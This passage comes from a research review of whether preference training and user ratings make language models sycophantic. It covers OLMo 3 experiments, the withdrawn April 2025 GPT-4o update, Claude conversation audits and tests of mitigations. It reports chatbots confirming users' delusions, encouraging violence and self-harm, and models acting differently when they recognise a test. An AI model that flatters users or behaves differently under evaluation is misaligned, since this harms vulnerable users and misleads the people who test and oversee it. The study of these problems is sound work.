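Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Fine-tuning on examples raised social sycophancy by 27 to 35 points. Most of that increase came from emotional validation and indirect language, while the base models already tended to accept a user's framing. The fine-tuning examples that most strongly activated the models' internal sycophancy direction often included named characters and words such as "glad" and "pleased", so stories and role-play written for training may be one source of the sycophancy.

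Some of the high rates in the table for base models in the first test may reflect unstable answers more than deference to the user. Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3, at the end of its first pretraining stage, abandoned an assigned verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark.

The choice of test also affects which training stage appears to cause sycophancy. On Blank and colleagues' measure, preference training raised OLMo 3's rate of giving way by 20 points, whereas its score in the table rose by only 3.3. Blank and colleagues used short objections, mostly without any argument, on questions that every model in the study had first answered correctly. The rebuttals behind the table already swayed the model about 60% of the time before preference training, which left less room for an increase, so strong rebuttals may hide a change that milder objections would reveal.

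The source of the data is the more serious limitation for judging human ratings. GPT models judged Tülu 3's preference pairs, and OLMo 3's combined GPT judgments with a rule that treated a large model's answers as better than a small model's. A small effect from such data doesn't show that human ratings would have had a small effect.

Human ratings could also have influenced the example answers indirectly, because commercial models already trained on preferences wrote many of them. If ratings made those models sycophantic, the open models could have learned sycophancy by imitating them, and a comparison of training stages would make the examples look like the source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges this possibility and reports one preliminary check. A separate dataset of human preferences activated the sycophancy direction less than both the example data and the preference data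 used to train the open models. This suggests that human choices are not unusually sycophantic by that measure, but it can't show what the commercial models passed on.

### Controlled training with AI-made preferences

Blank and colleagues controlled the comparison much more closely. They trained 15 models from the same version of OLMo 3, on the same prompts and with the same method, and changed only which two models wrote the chosen and rejected answers. A trained model's tendency to give way depended on how the two answer-writing models' own rates of giving way compared, and the logarithm of the ratio between those rates accounted for 76% of the variation among the trained models.

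The contrast between chosen and rejected answers mattered more than the chosen answers themselves. Training OLMo 3 only to imitate the chosen answers raised sycophancy by less than half as much as the original method, while six other methods that learn from chosen and rejected pairs raised it at least as much. The effect also came from examples throughout the data. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible made no difference, and about 75,000 random pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect.

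This design meets nearly all the conditions of the ideal test and shows that preference training can cause sycophancy. It does not test satisfaction ratings, because nobody rated the answers, but the finding could still apply to them. The larger models in the study tended to be more sycophantic, and larger models usually write better answers, which raters would be right to prefer. Training on ratings that simply reward quality might therefore make a model more sycophantic, even if no rater had seen any sycophancy. The effect would probably be weaker than in OLMo 3, since human preference data usually compare answers from many models. When GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models, the rise in sycophancy was less than half as large as with the full data.

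Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the reward used to train copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. The copies were trained on 30,823 prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, with an AI judge scoring their answers by written criteria. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, one copy was trained under criteria that emphasised the value and another under criteria that favoured its opposite. Claude Opus wrote the criteria from instructions that did not mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria plainly called for it. The social harmony criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

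After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to favour these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, and the copies trained to favour their opposites did so in 36.9%. The difference of 2.95 percentage points was small but had the same sign for all 20 values. It grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, and was still growing when training ended. A copy trained under a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of cases, so favouring the values added about two points and favouring their opposites removed about one.

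The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a reward based on well-meant criteria can teach inappropriate agreement, but not how often this happens in commercial training. It also makes AI judges a plausible alternative to human raters as an explanation for sycophancy, particularly in a model whose developer used both.

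### Warmth and user profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher, which showed that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer might want a warm assistant for reasons unrelated to ratings, in which case this is a separate cause of sycophancy. Ratings could also reward warmth, since the audits found that people prefer answers with more emotional validation and gentler wording. Training on those ratings would then make the model more sycophantic even if raters never preferred a false answer to a true one. Isley and colleagues' rewritten verdicts show that warmth and agreement can be separated, but a model that learns warmth from training data may learn agreement along with it.

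Bhattacharjee and colleagues also increased inappropriate agreement without further training. They gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, a fixed set of messages from invented users who made doubtful claims. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to details that fitted the user.

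Conversation history had a smaller effect. Without any profile, a long earlier conversation containing personal details raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the details belonged to another person. A conversation of the same length about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by about 1.5 points. When that technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile's effect shrank from 6.97 to 3.87 points.

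These results make it harder to infer the effect of ratings by observing a chatbot in use. If a company adds a memory feature at about the same time as a new reward, users may notice more flattery and blame the wrong change. But a profile only brings out a tendency that the model already has, which some earlier training must have produced. The wide range between models suggests that developers' choices can affect it, although a model that almost never agrees inappropriately may also have less tendency for a profile to bring out. The 6.97 points for profiles and the 2.95 for judging criteria can't be ranked as causes, because the first is an average over 14 finished models and the second comes from a short training run on one small model.

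### Where the reliability and causal claims come apart

Some of these experiments support the reliability claim but are evidence against the causal claim. Claude 2's reward model sometimes scored a persuasive error above a correction, yet best-of-N selection with it reduced sycophancy in two of the three tests. The public reward models in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* favoured the wrong answer on about a third of prompts, but selection on most of the others made the model more truthful. Optimising for a reward that is too unreliable to trust alone can therefore still, on balance, make a model less sycophantic.

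The opposite happened in OLMo 3. Its preference labels seldom favoured answers that endorsed a false premise over those that did not, but they favoured answers that endorsed a true premise 87.3% of the time. Human raters were much worse at making this distinction in the audits of Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, although those audits involved different graders and kinds of prompt. Even though its labels distinguished true premises from false ones so well, OLMo 3 became more than twice as likely to abandon a correct answer.

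Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tülu 3. Its official preference training, based on GPT's judgments of answers from many models, had slightly reduced its tendency to give way. They kept the starting model and the prompts but replaced the answers, taking every chosen answer from a large model and every rejected answer from a small one, and the tendency then more than doubled.

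## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Training experiments can isolate the effect of one signal, but few use the ratings that companies collect from their own users. Deployed chatbots show what happens when a company relies on those ratings, though companies change many things at once and publish little of what they measure. In the best-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

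### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published a short explanation of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week of the withdrawal and a much fuller report on 2 May. In the fuller report, OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in ChatGPT a year earlier. For each update, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them in a single model. The changes combined in the April update included ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

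The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users.

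The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some of them thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The model's test results were good, and OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it responded well. OpenAI later described the decision as "the wrong call".

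The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says the withdrawn model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

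This is strong evidence for the reliability claim, because users' approval decided the release of a model that OpenAI began to withdraw four days later. The A/B tests probably measured correctly that users liked the model, but OpenAI was wrong to treat this as a sign that the model was better. OpenAI has not published the A/B results, so outsiders can't tell how large the preference was or whether a minority strongly disliked the model. The judgement that the model was worse is also OpenAI's own, but it did not invent the standard afterwards, since its written rules for its models' behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

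The episode is much weaker evidence that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy. OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part" in combination with the others. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, OpenAI blamed feedback more, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

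Changes that look harmless separately could cause trouble together. Suppose the existing rewards score correction 0.10 higher than agreement, a reward gap of −0.10. The thumbs reward adds 0.06 to the gap, and two other changes add 0.03 each. Any one of them alone leaves the gap negative, but all three raise it to +0.02, and the model starts to become more sycophantic. Removing any one of the three would have prevented this, so calling the thumbs reward the sole cause would be misleading.

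A training run with every change except the thumbs reward would have shown whether that reward was necessary for the sycophancy, and a run with the thumbs reward alone would have shown whether it was sufficient. OpenAI tested the changes individually before combining them, so it may have had something close to the second run, but it published no sycophancy scores for either. Restoring the old model does not help identify the cause, because it reversed all the changes at once.

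It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. On the day of the second report, the programmer Simon Willison expressed surprise that OpenAI had collected the clicks for a couple of years but had apparently never before used them to influence the model in this way. Yet OpenAI's first account described teaching its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as though this were normal practice. If earlier versions had also learned from the clicks, the update changed how much they counted or how training used them, and its timing is weaker evidence of what happens when a developer first introduces such a signal.

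User feedback also helped to expose the fault. OpenAI was monitoring that feedback when it decided to withdraw the model, and it thanked "everyone who's spoken up". In a public complaint, unlike a click, a user can explain what is wrong, quote several replies and compare them with what the model told somebody else. The product had 500 million weekly users, so even an uncommon reaction could produce many complaints. OpenAI does not say whether the share of thumbs-down clicks rose after the release, so the episode shows that written criticism worked but not that the ratings corrected themselves.

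### How users rated conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, covers a year of ratings from ordinary use, whereas the GPT-4o case covers a few days and includes no published ratings. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Mrinank Sharma, who led the study, was also first author of the 2023 paper on sycophancy.

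Claude models graded each kind of potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for false beliefs, which the researchers call reality distortion, is the closest to sycophancy. A conversation is graded moderate if the assistant validates a questionable belief and severe if it confirms a delusion. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it allows mild and moderate to be confused, and that difference determines whether a conversation was flagged.

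An analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, such as answering "CONFIRMED" to a user who believed that relatives and government agents were conspiring to watch them. Claude rarely invented the false information itself. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

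The ratings came from a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of potential, users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of flagged conversations than of rated conversations overall. The pattern held across subject areas, so a tendency to rate personal conversations generously can't fully explain it.

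When transcripts contained signs of actual harm, the share of thumbs-up was still above average if users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the conversation, but well below average if they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". Users who had acted against their values often expressed regret, while most of those who adopted false beliefs never seemed to realise it. Users can give a low rating for a harm they have noticed, but those who still believe a false claim have no reason to mark it down.

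Flagged replies are not always worse, which limits what the results can show about reliability. In one of the study's invented examples, a user with a report due at five o'clock has not eaten by one, can't think straight and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The grader counted the first as supporting disempowerment, but an Anthropic reward model scored it 0.84 and the second −0.14. Many people would also prefer the first reply. The ratings for reality distortion are therefore better evidence for the reliability claim than the ratings for firm advice that the user requested.

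Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with flagged and ordinary conversations alike, and satisfied and dissatisfied users are normally equally likely to leave a rating. Ordinary conversations then receive 80% thumbs-up. If satisfied users in flagged conversations are twice as likely to leave a rating, perhaps because they feel attached to the assistant, those conversations receive 89%, even though users liked them no better. Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn that the rated sample is not typical of Claude's traffic and may contain too many problematic conversations.

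This weakens the study as evidence about what users in general prefer. It matters less for a developer deciding whether to train on the clicks, because the reward model would learn from the same unrepresentative sample. A more serious problem is that the study could not compare different replies to the same message. If users in certain conversations rate every reply generously, a reward model might learn to raise the scores of all replies in those conversations by the same amount. Under the exponential formula for training, that increase cancels out, so the clicks would make a model more sycophantic only if validating replies scored higher than the alternatives to the same message.

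The researchers tested this more directly with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and the reward model picked the best by best-of-N sampling. Picking from more replies barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The reward model did not share the strong tilt towards such answers that the raw clicks seemed to have, but it did not correct the behaviour either. The grader sometimes classified near-identical replies differently, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

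The flagged share of rated conversations rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers could not attribute the rise to those models. Users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users also have less reason to complain as models make fewer basic mistakes, so personal conversations may make up more of the ratings. A developer who kept training on ratings would then learn increasingly from conversations in which ratings are a poor guide to quality.

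### Chat logs from people who reported harm

The Claude study examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow one person over weeks or months. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, followed 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families had reported it. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, 81% of them with GPT-4o. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

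A Gemini model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour. On a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority view of human annotators 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the annotators. The model labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic according to one figure in the paper, and more than 80% according to another.

Both figures overstate sycophancy as most researchers define it, because the label covers any message that summarises what the user just said. Such summaries, which a good listener also offers, appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. A better indication is the 37.5% of messages in which the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that an idea was "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

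The chatbots also sometimes supported dangerous intentions. After the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7%. Moore and colleagues elsewhere put the rate of encouragement at 17%, apparently confusing the two figures. After the 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

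The logs contain no ratings, but they show how long people kept talking, which some developers also treat as a sign of satisfaction. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was more than 50% longer. A reward for keeping users talking could therefore favour such messages. The correlation doesn't show that these messages prolonged the conversations, since a user who is already absorbed may be more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep writing.

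These 19 people took part because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how common such cases are. It has no comparison group of unharmed heavy users, so it can't show whether the chatbots flattered these participants more than they flattered other people. It also can't link their experiences to the April update or the thumbs reward, because OpenAI ran several versions of GPT-4o and the participants' use was not limited to the days when that update was live.

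### Sycophancy in current models

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. It tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, for sycophancy on fixed prompts and in early A/B tests with users. Wizwand lists the fixed-prompt results in *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* and the A/B results in *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*.

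Anthropic has reported improvements too. *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026) summarises the company's results for the models it released in late 2025. Those models also did better than every other leading model tested in November 2025 on the sycophancy measure in Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. Anthropic gives a more recent comparison in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model, dated 30 June 2026.

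| Newer model | Earlier model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, main version | GPT-4o | Score on fixed prompts fell from 14.5 to 5.2 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | GPT-4o | Score on fixed prompts fell from 14.5 to 4 |
| GPT-5, main version | GPT-4o | In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Scores for sycophancy and encouraging delusions fell by 70 to 85% |
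| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sycophancy "markedly improved" |

All these results come from the developers, who compared new models with their own earlier ones. The developers used different tests, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. A 75% fall does not show how much sycophancy remains, since it may have been common or rare before. But the result shows that an A/B test can detect sycophancy when the developer measures it separately from user satisfaction, which OpenAI had not done in April 2025.

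Independent tests suggest that a good deal of sycophancy remains, since the 11 models in the *Science* study and the newer GPT-5.4-mini tended to take the user's side. Real use can also reveal problems in a model that scores well on tests. About 60% of the Claude conversations from December 2025 were with Sonnet 4.5, one of the models reported to have improved greatly, yet sycophantic validation was still the most common mechanism of reality distortion that week.

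Reducing sycophancy may also make replies worse in other ways. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies than its predecessor, meaning ones that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer who measured only sycophancy would consider such a model a clear improvement, even though some users would have good reason to rate it lower.

Recent models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic announced its newest models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A post on the forum LessWrong, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), drew attention to a figure in their system card. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from an automated audit, an investigator using tools that read the model's internal activity found signs that the model had treated the situation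 as a test and let this affect a real choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect. If a model flatters less when it thinks it is being tested, scores from staged conversations will understate how sycophantic it is with real users.

Developers disclose little about how they now use satisfaction signals in training. OpenAI's May 2025 report did not give the weights on its rewards. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback "continues to play a central role" in training after the first stage, although developers now often add artificial data based on written principles. They were describing the industry in general and did not say how Anthropic uses its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes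 reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, but does not name the reward signals or mention user ratings.

Without that information, we can't tell from GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores whether satisfaction signals caused the earlier sycophancy. OpenAI might have removed the thumbs reward, reduced its weight, or kept it and added a stronger penalty for sycophancy, and any of these could have lowered the scores.

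## Tests of corrected and alternative reward signals

A developer who stops relying on satisfaction ratings needs another reward signal, so the case against ratings depends partly on how well the alternatives work. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said which changes to their rewards, if any, made their newer models less sycophantic, but several research groups have altered a reward or its training data and published the results.

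### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

The smallest repair keeps the existing reward model and subtracts an amount, λ (lambda), from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives how large the penalty should be:

λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scored 1.0 and every correction 0.5, so m₁ / m₀ is exp(0.5β) and λ is 0.5 for any β. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for agreeing answers makes the two rewards equal, so agreement stays at its base rate of 30% instead of rising to 41% at β = 1.

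If scores vary within each group, the right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure, β. In another earlier example, agreeing answers all scored 1, while 5% of corrections scored 3 and the rest scored 0. The formula gives a penalty of 0.33 at β = 1 and none at β = 2, because at β = 2 the few corrections that scored 3 already reduce agreement. A developer who subtracted the average gap of 0.85 would penalise agreement more than necessary.

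The penalty preserves most of what the model learned from the ratings. It lowers the reward for every agreeing answer to a given prompt by the same amount, so a clear correction still scores higher than a muddled one. The researchers prove that, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy, the policy trained with the penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training. But the penalty only stops agreement from rising above the 30% present before training, which is a serious limitation if most sycophancy comes from earlier stages.

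The researchers did not train a model with the penalty. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also propose a single λ for all false-belief prompts, which keeps average agreement steady but may let agreement rise on some prompts and fall on others. Both versions require a way to identify when the user is wrong and a detector that recognises agreement. Users often imply their beliefs, and an answer can support a belief through what it leaves out. A model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for instance by congratulating the user on their untapped potential without mentioning the ten per cent figure.

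Papadatos and Freedman tested a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to score an answer's sycophancy from the internal activity of UltraRM, an open reward model. They then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. A language model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the researchers selected the comment with the highest reward. They measured how much more often the comments became warmer when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. As the number of comments to choose from increased, this difference grew with the original reward but shrank with the penalty.

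The result suggests that a reward model can contain the information needed to correct its own bias. Training a language model with the corrected reward would be a harder test, because the model could learn to evade the probe. The measure would also miss sycophancy in a model that overpraised every poem equally. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the comments became less useful, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

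### Changing the raters or the data

Raters may favour answers that share their own mistakes, though this is still untested. If they do, a developer could ask someone other than the prompt's author to judge. The drawback is that a stranger can check whether a shortened email is grammatical, but only the person who asked for it knows whether it left out an important detail.

Another option is to have experts rate answers instead of crowdworkers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two groups using MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair disagreed about half the time, so hiring experts does not produce one authoritative verdict.

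Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order because their differences on individual answers largely cancelled out. A reward model learns from the individual answers, so Jha still expects the choice of raters to affect it, but did not train one to test this. The study also did not label which answers agreed with the user, so it can't show whether experts are less drawn to agreement.

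Fact-checking more directly helps raters who can't tell which answer is true. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working with language models and search tools matched a trusted set of human labels better than people working alone, especially on questions with an objective answer. The trusted labels were also human preferences, so the comparison would not reveal a bias that the raters shared with the people who made those labels.

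Careful rating is slow and can be expensive. Annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, could use any tools to check facts, and each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. At that pace, one person would need about 825 working days to make one such comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts in OpenAI's early reward-model data. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered experts $250 an hour. If an expert also needed 12 minutes, each comparison would cost $50.

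An easier fix is to discard unreliable choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that an annotator's answer may record a stable preference, a weak one that depends on the context, or no preference at all. In a test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences. This filter removes noise, but it would keep the choices of someone who strongly and consistently likes being agreed with.

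Developers could also rebalance the preference data before training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing it by whether the user's claim is valid, then reweighting it so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correction. There is some evidence that balance matters. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a training set, based on work by Azarbal and colleagues, in which users give only correct solutions to arithmetic problems and the assistant confirms them. A model trained on these examples also confirms wrong solutions.

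Reweighting alone may not be enough, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced data. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement even when users had made invalid moral claims, so giving those conversations more weight would strengthen the bias. With less weight on them, the reward model would have to generalise from conversations in which users were right, where agreement is usually the better response. Someone would have to judge the conversations with invalid claims again, by a better standard.

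### Ratings given after the outcome

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people rate it afterwards. Their main setting was an online shop where a chatbot could see every product's features but the customer had to ask about them. For example, the chatbot might tell a customer who needed an 8K television that a set had 8K resolution, and the customer would discover after buying it that it did not.

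Researchers trained some shopping chatbots on ratings given at the end of the conversation and others on ratings given after the customer learned whether the purchase met their requirement. A large language model played the customer and supplied the ratings. With immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell, because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With ratings given in hindsight, both satisfaction and the value of the purchases rose.

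Two hundred people then shopped with the trained chatbots. A shopper scored −1 if the product they bought failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so somebody who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

| Result in the human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
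|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants gave almost the same immediate ratings to a chatbot that misled them as to one that served them well. This strongly supports the claim that immediate ratings are unreliable, because the participants were real people and the outcome did not depend on anyone's opinion. Training with hindsight barely lowered immediate satisfaction, so the more truthful chatbot cannot have been much less pleasant to use. The study is weaker evidence about training on human ratings, because a language model produced the ratings used in training.

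In practice, a developer can't wait for every user to act on every answer. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the outcome and showed the result to the rater. The simulation can be imperfect, because the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating as long as the simulation's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. But it is harder to be confident about what will happen if a user refuses to apologise to a sister than about whether a television has 8K resolution. The benefit outside shopping also looks modest. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the one trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the one trained on hindsight ratings 66.7%.

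A developer who judges a model by outcomes might also tolerate some flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary language model wrote measurably sycophantic responses, yet people who consulted it made more accurate choices on average where a correct answer existed. Making the model more sycophantic weakened its tendency to make people's choices more alike.

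After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", without explaining how it would measure this. Asking users for a later rating, without telling them the outcome, helps only if they have since discovered that the advice was bad. In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, most users who adopted false beliefs never seemed to realise it.

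The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives a further reason for doubt. They asked people how inclined they were to seek advice from AI and from friends and family. The preference for friends and family over AI was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, among users of the affirming chatbot than among users of the neutral one. This difference appeared early, lasted all three weeks, and was statistically associated with feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful, but not with greater certainty. A satisfaction survey after three weeks would probably still have favoured the affirming chatbot.

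Long-term signals are also hard to use in training. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, notes that developers rarely measure long-term outcomes and would struggle to turn them into frequent training signals. In the three-week trial, for example, a single rating at the end would not show which replies had helped or harmed a participant.

### Answer keys and AI judges

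When a question has a known answer, a developer can reward correctness and ignore whether the user liked the reply. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained three open models of about seven billion parameters this way in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. The models worked through problems in steps while a user pushed a wrong answer. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, and each step earned an extra reward for making the model more certain of the truth. The researchers report that the method improved truthfulness under pressure by 31.9% to 46.4% and preserved the models' general abilities.

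Grading against an answer key doesn't reward agreement for its own sake, but it works for only part of what people ask. It can't grade a condolence letter, and it gives the same reward to a clear explanation and a baffling one that reach the same result. Rewarding correctness discourages stubbornness only if the training also includes users who are right. Beigi and colleagues define their task so that the user is always mistaken, and a model could earn full marks on such problems by never giving way.

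AI judges with written criteria can make more comparisons than human annotators, with very little time and hardware. In Jha's study, each AI judge took one to two hours on a single workstation to assess 2,500 pairs of answers in both orders. At the Cheems annotators' pace, one person would need more than 60 working days to make 2,500 comparisons, although the Cheems annotators compared three answers at a time instead of two.

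AI judges seem to be much more consistent on some questions than others. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had a language model grade legal answers on criteria such as whether the source documents supported each claim. Using three other models as judges reversed only 1.2% of the resulting preferences. Jha asked AI judges for an overall preference, and they changed their choice on 24 to 45% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. Those judges also agreed with crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more than with experts, so they may not be a good substitute for expertise.

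Applying criteria consistently wouldn't prevent sycophancy if the criteria reward it, as the "social harmony" criteria did in the training experiments. Even with good criteria, a developer can't learn everything from a judge that they could from a user. A judge can be instructed to reward short sentences, but its scores won't show that a particular user was still confused or didn't own the oven a recipe called for.

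### Overcorrection

A model can score well on most sycophancy tests by never changing its answers, even though users are sometimes right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often four small open models dropped a correct answer because the user objected, and how often they fixed a wrong answer after seeing a reference note with real evidence. They trained each model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, either only to resist pressure or to resist pressure and accept evidence.

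The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama 3.1 on three sets of questions: PopQA, which covers obscure people and things; EX-FEVER, which tests whether the model can tell if claims are true; and AQuA, which contains math problems. A good result is a fall in the third column and a rise in the fourth.

| Questions | Training | Giving in to pressure | Accepting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
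| PopQA | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 |
| AQuA | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, the model initially answered about 63% of the questions correctly, so when it learned to resist pressure, it lost roughly as many good corrections as it saved correct answers. The PopQA results show that this trade-off is not inevitable. Training on both goals usually helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, it did not improve both behaviours at once. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one alone.

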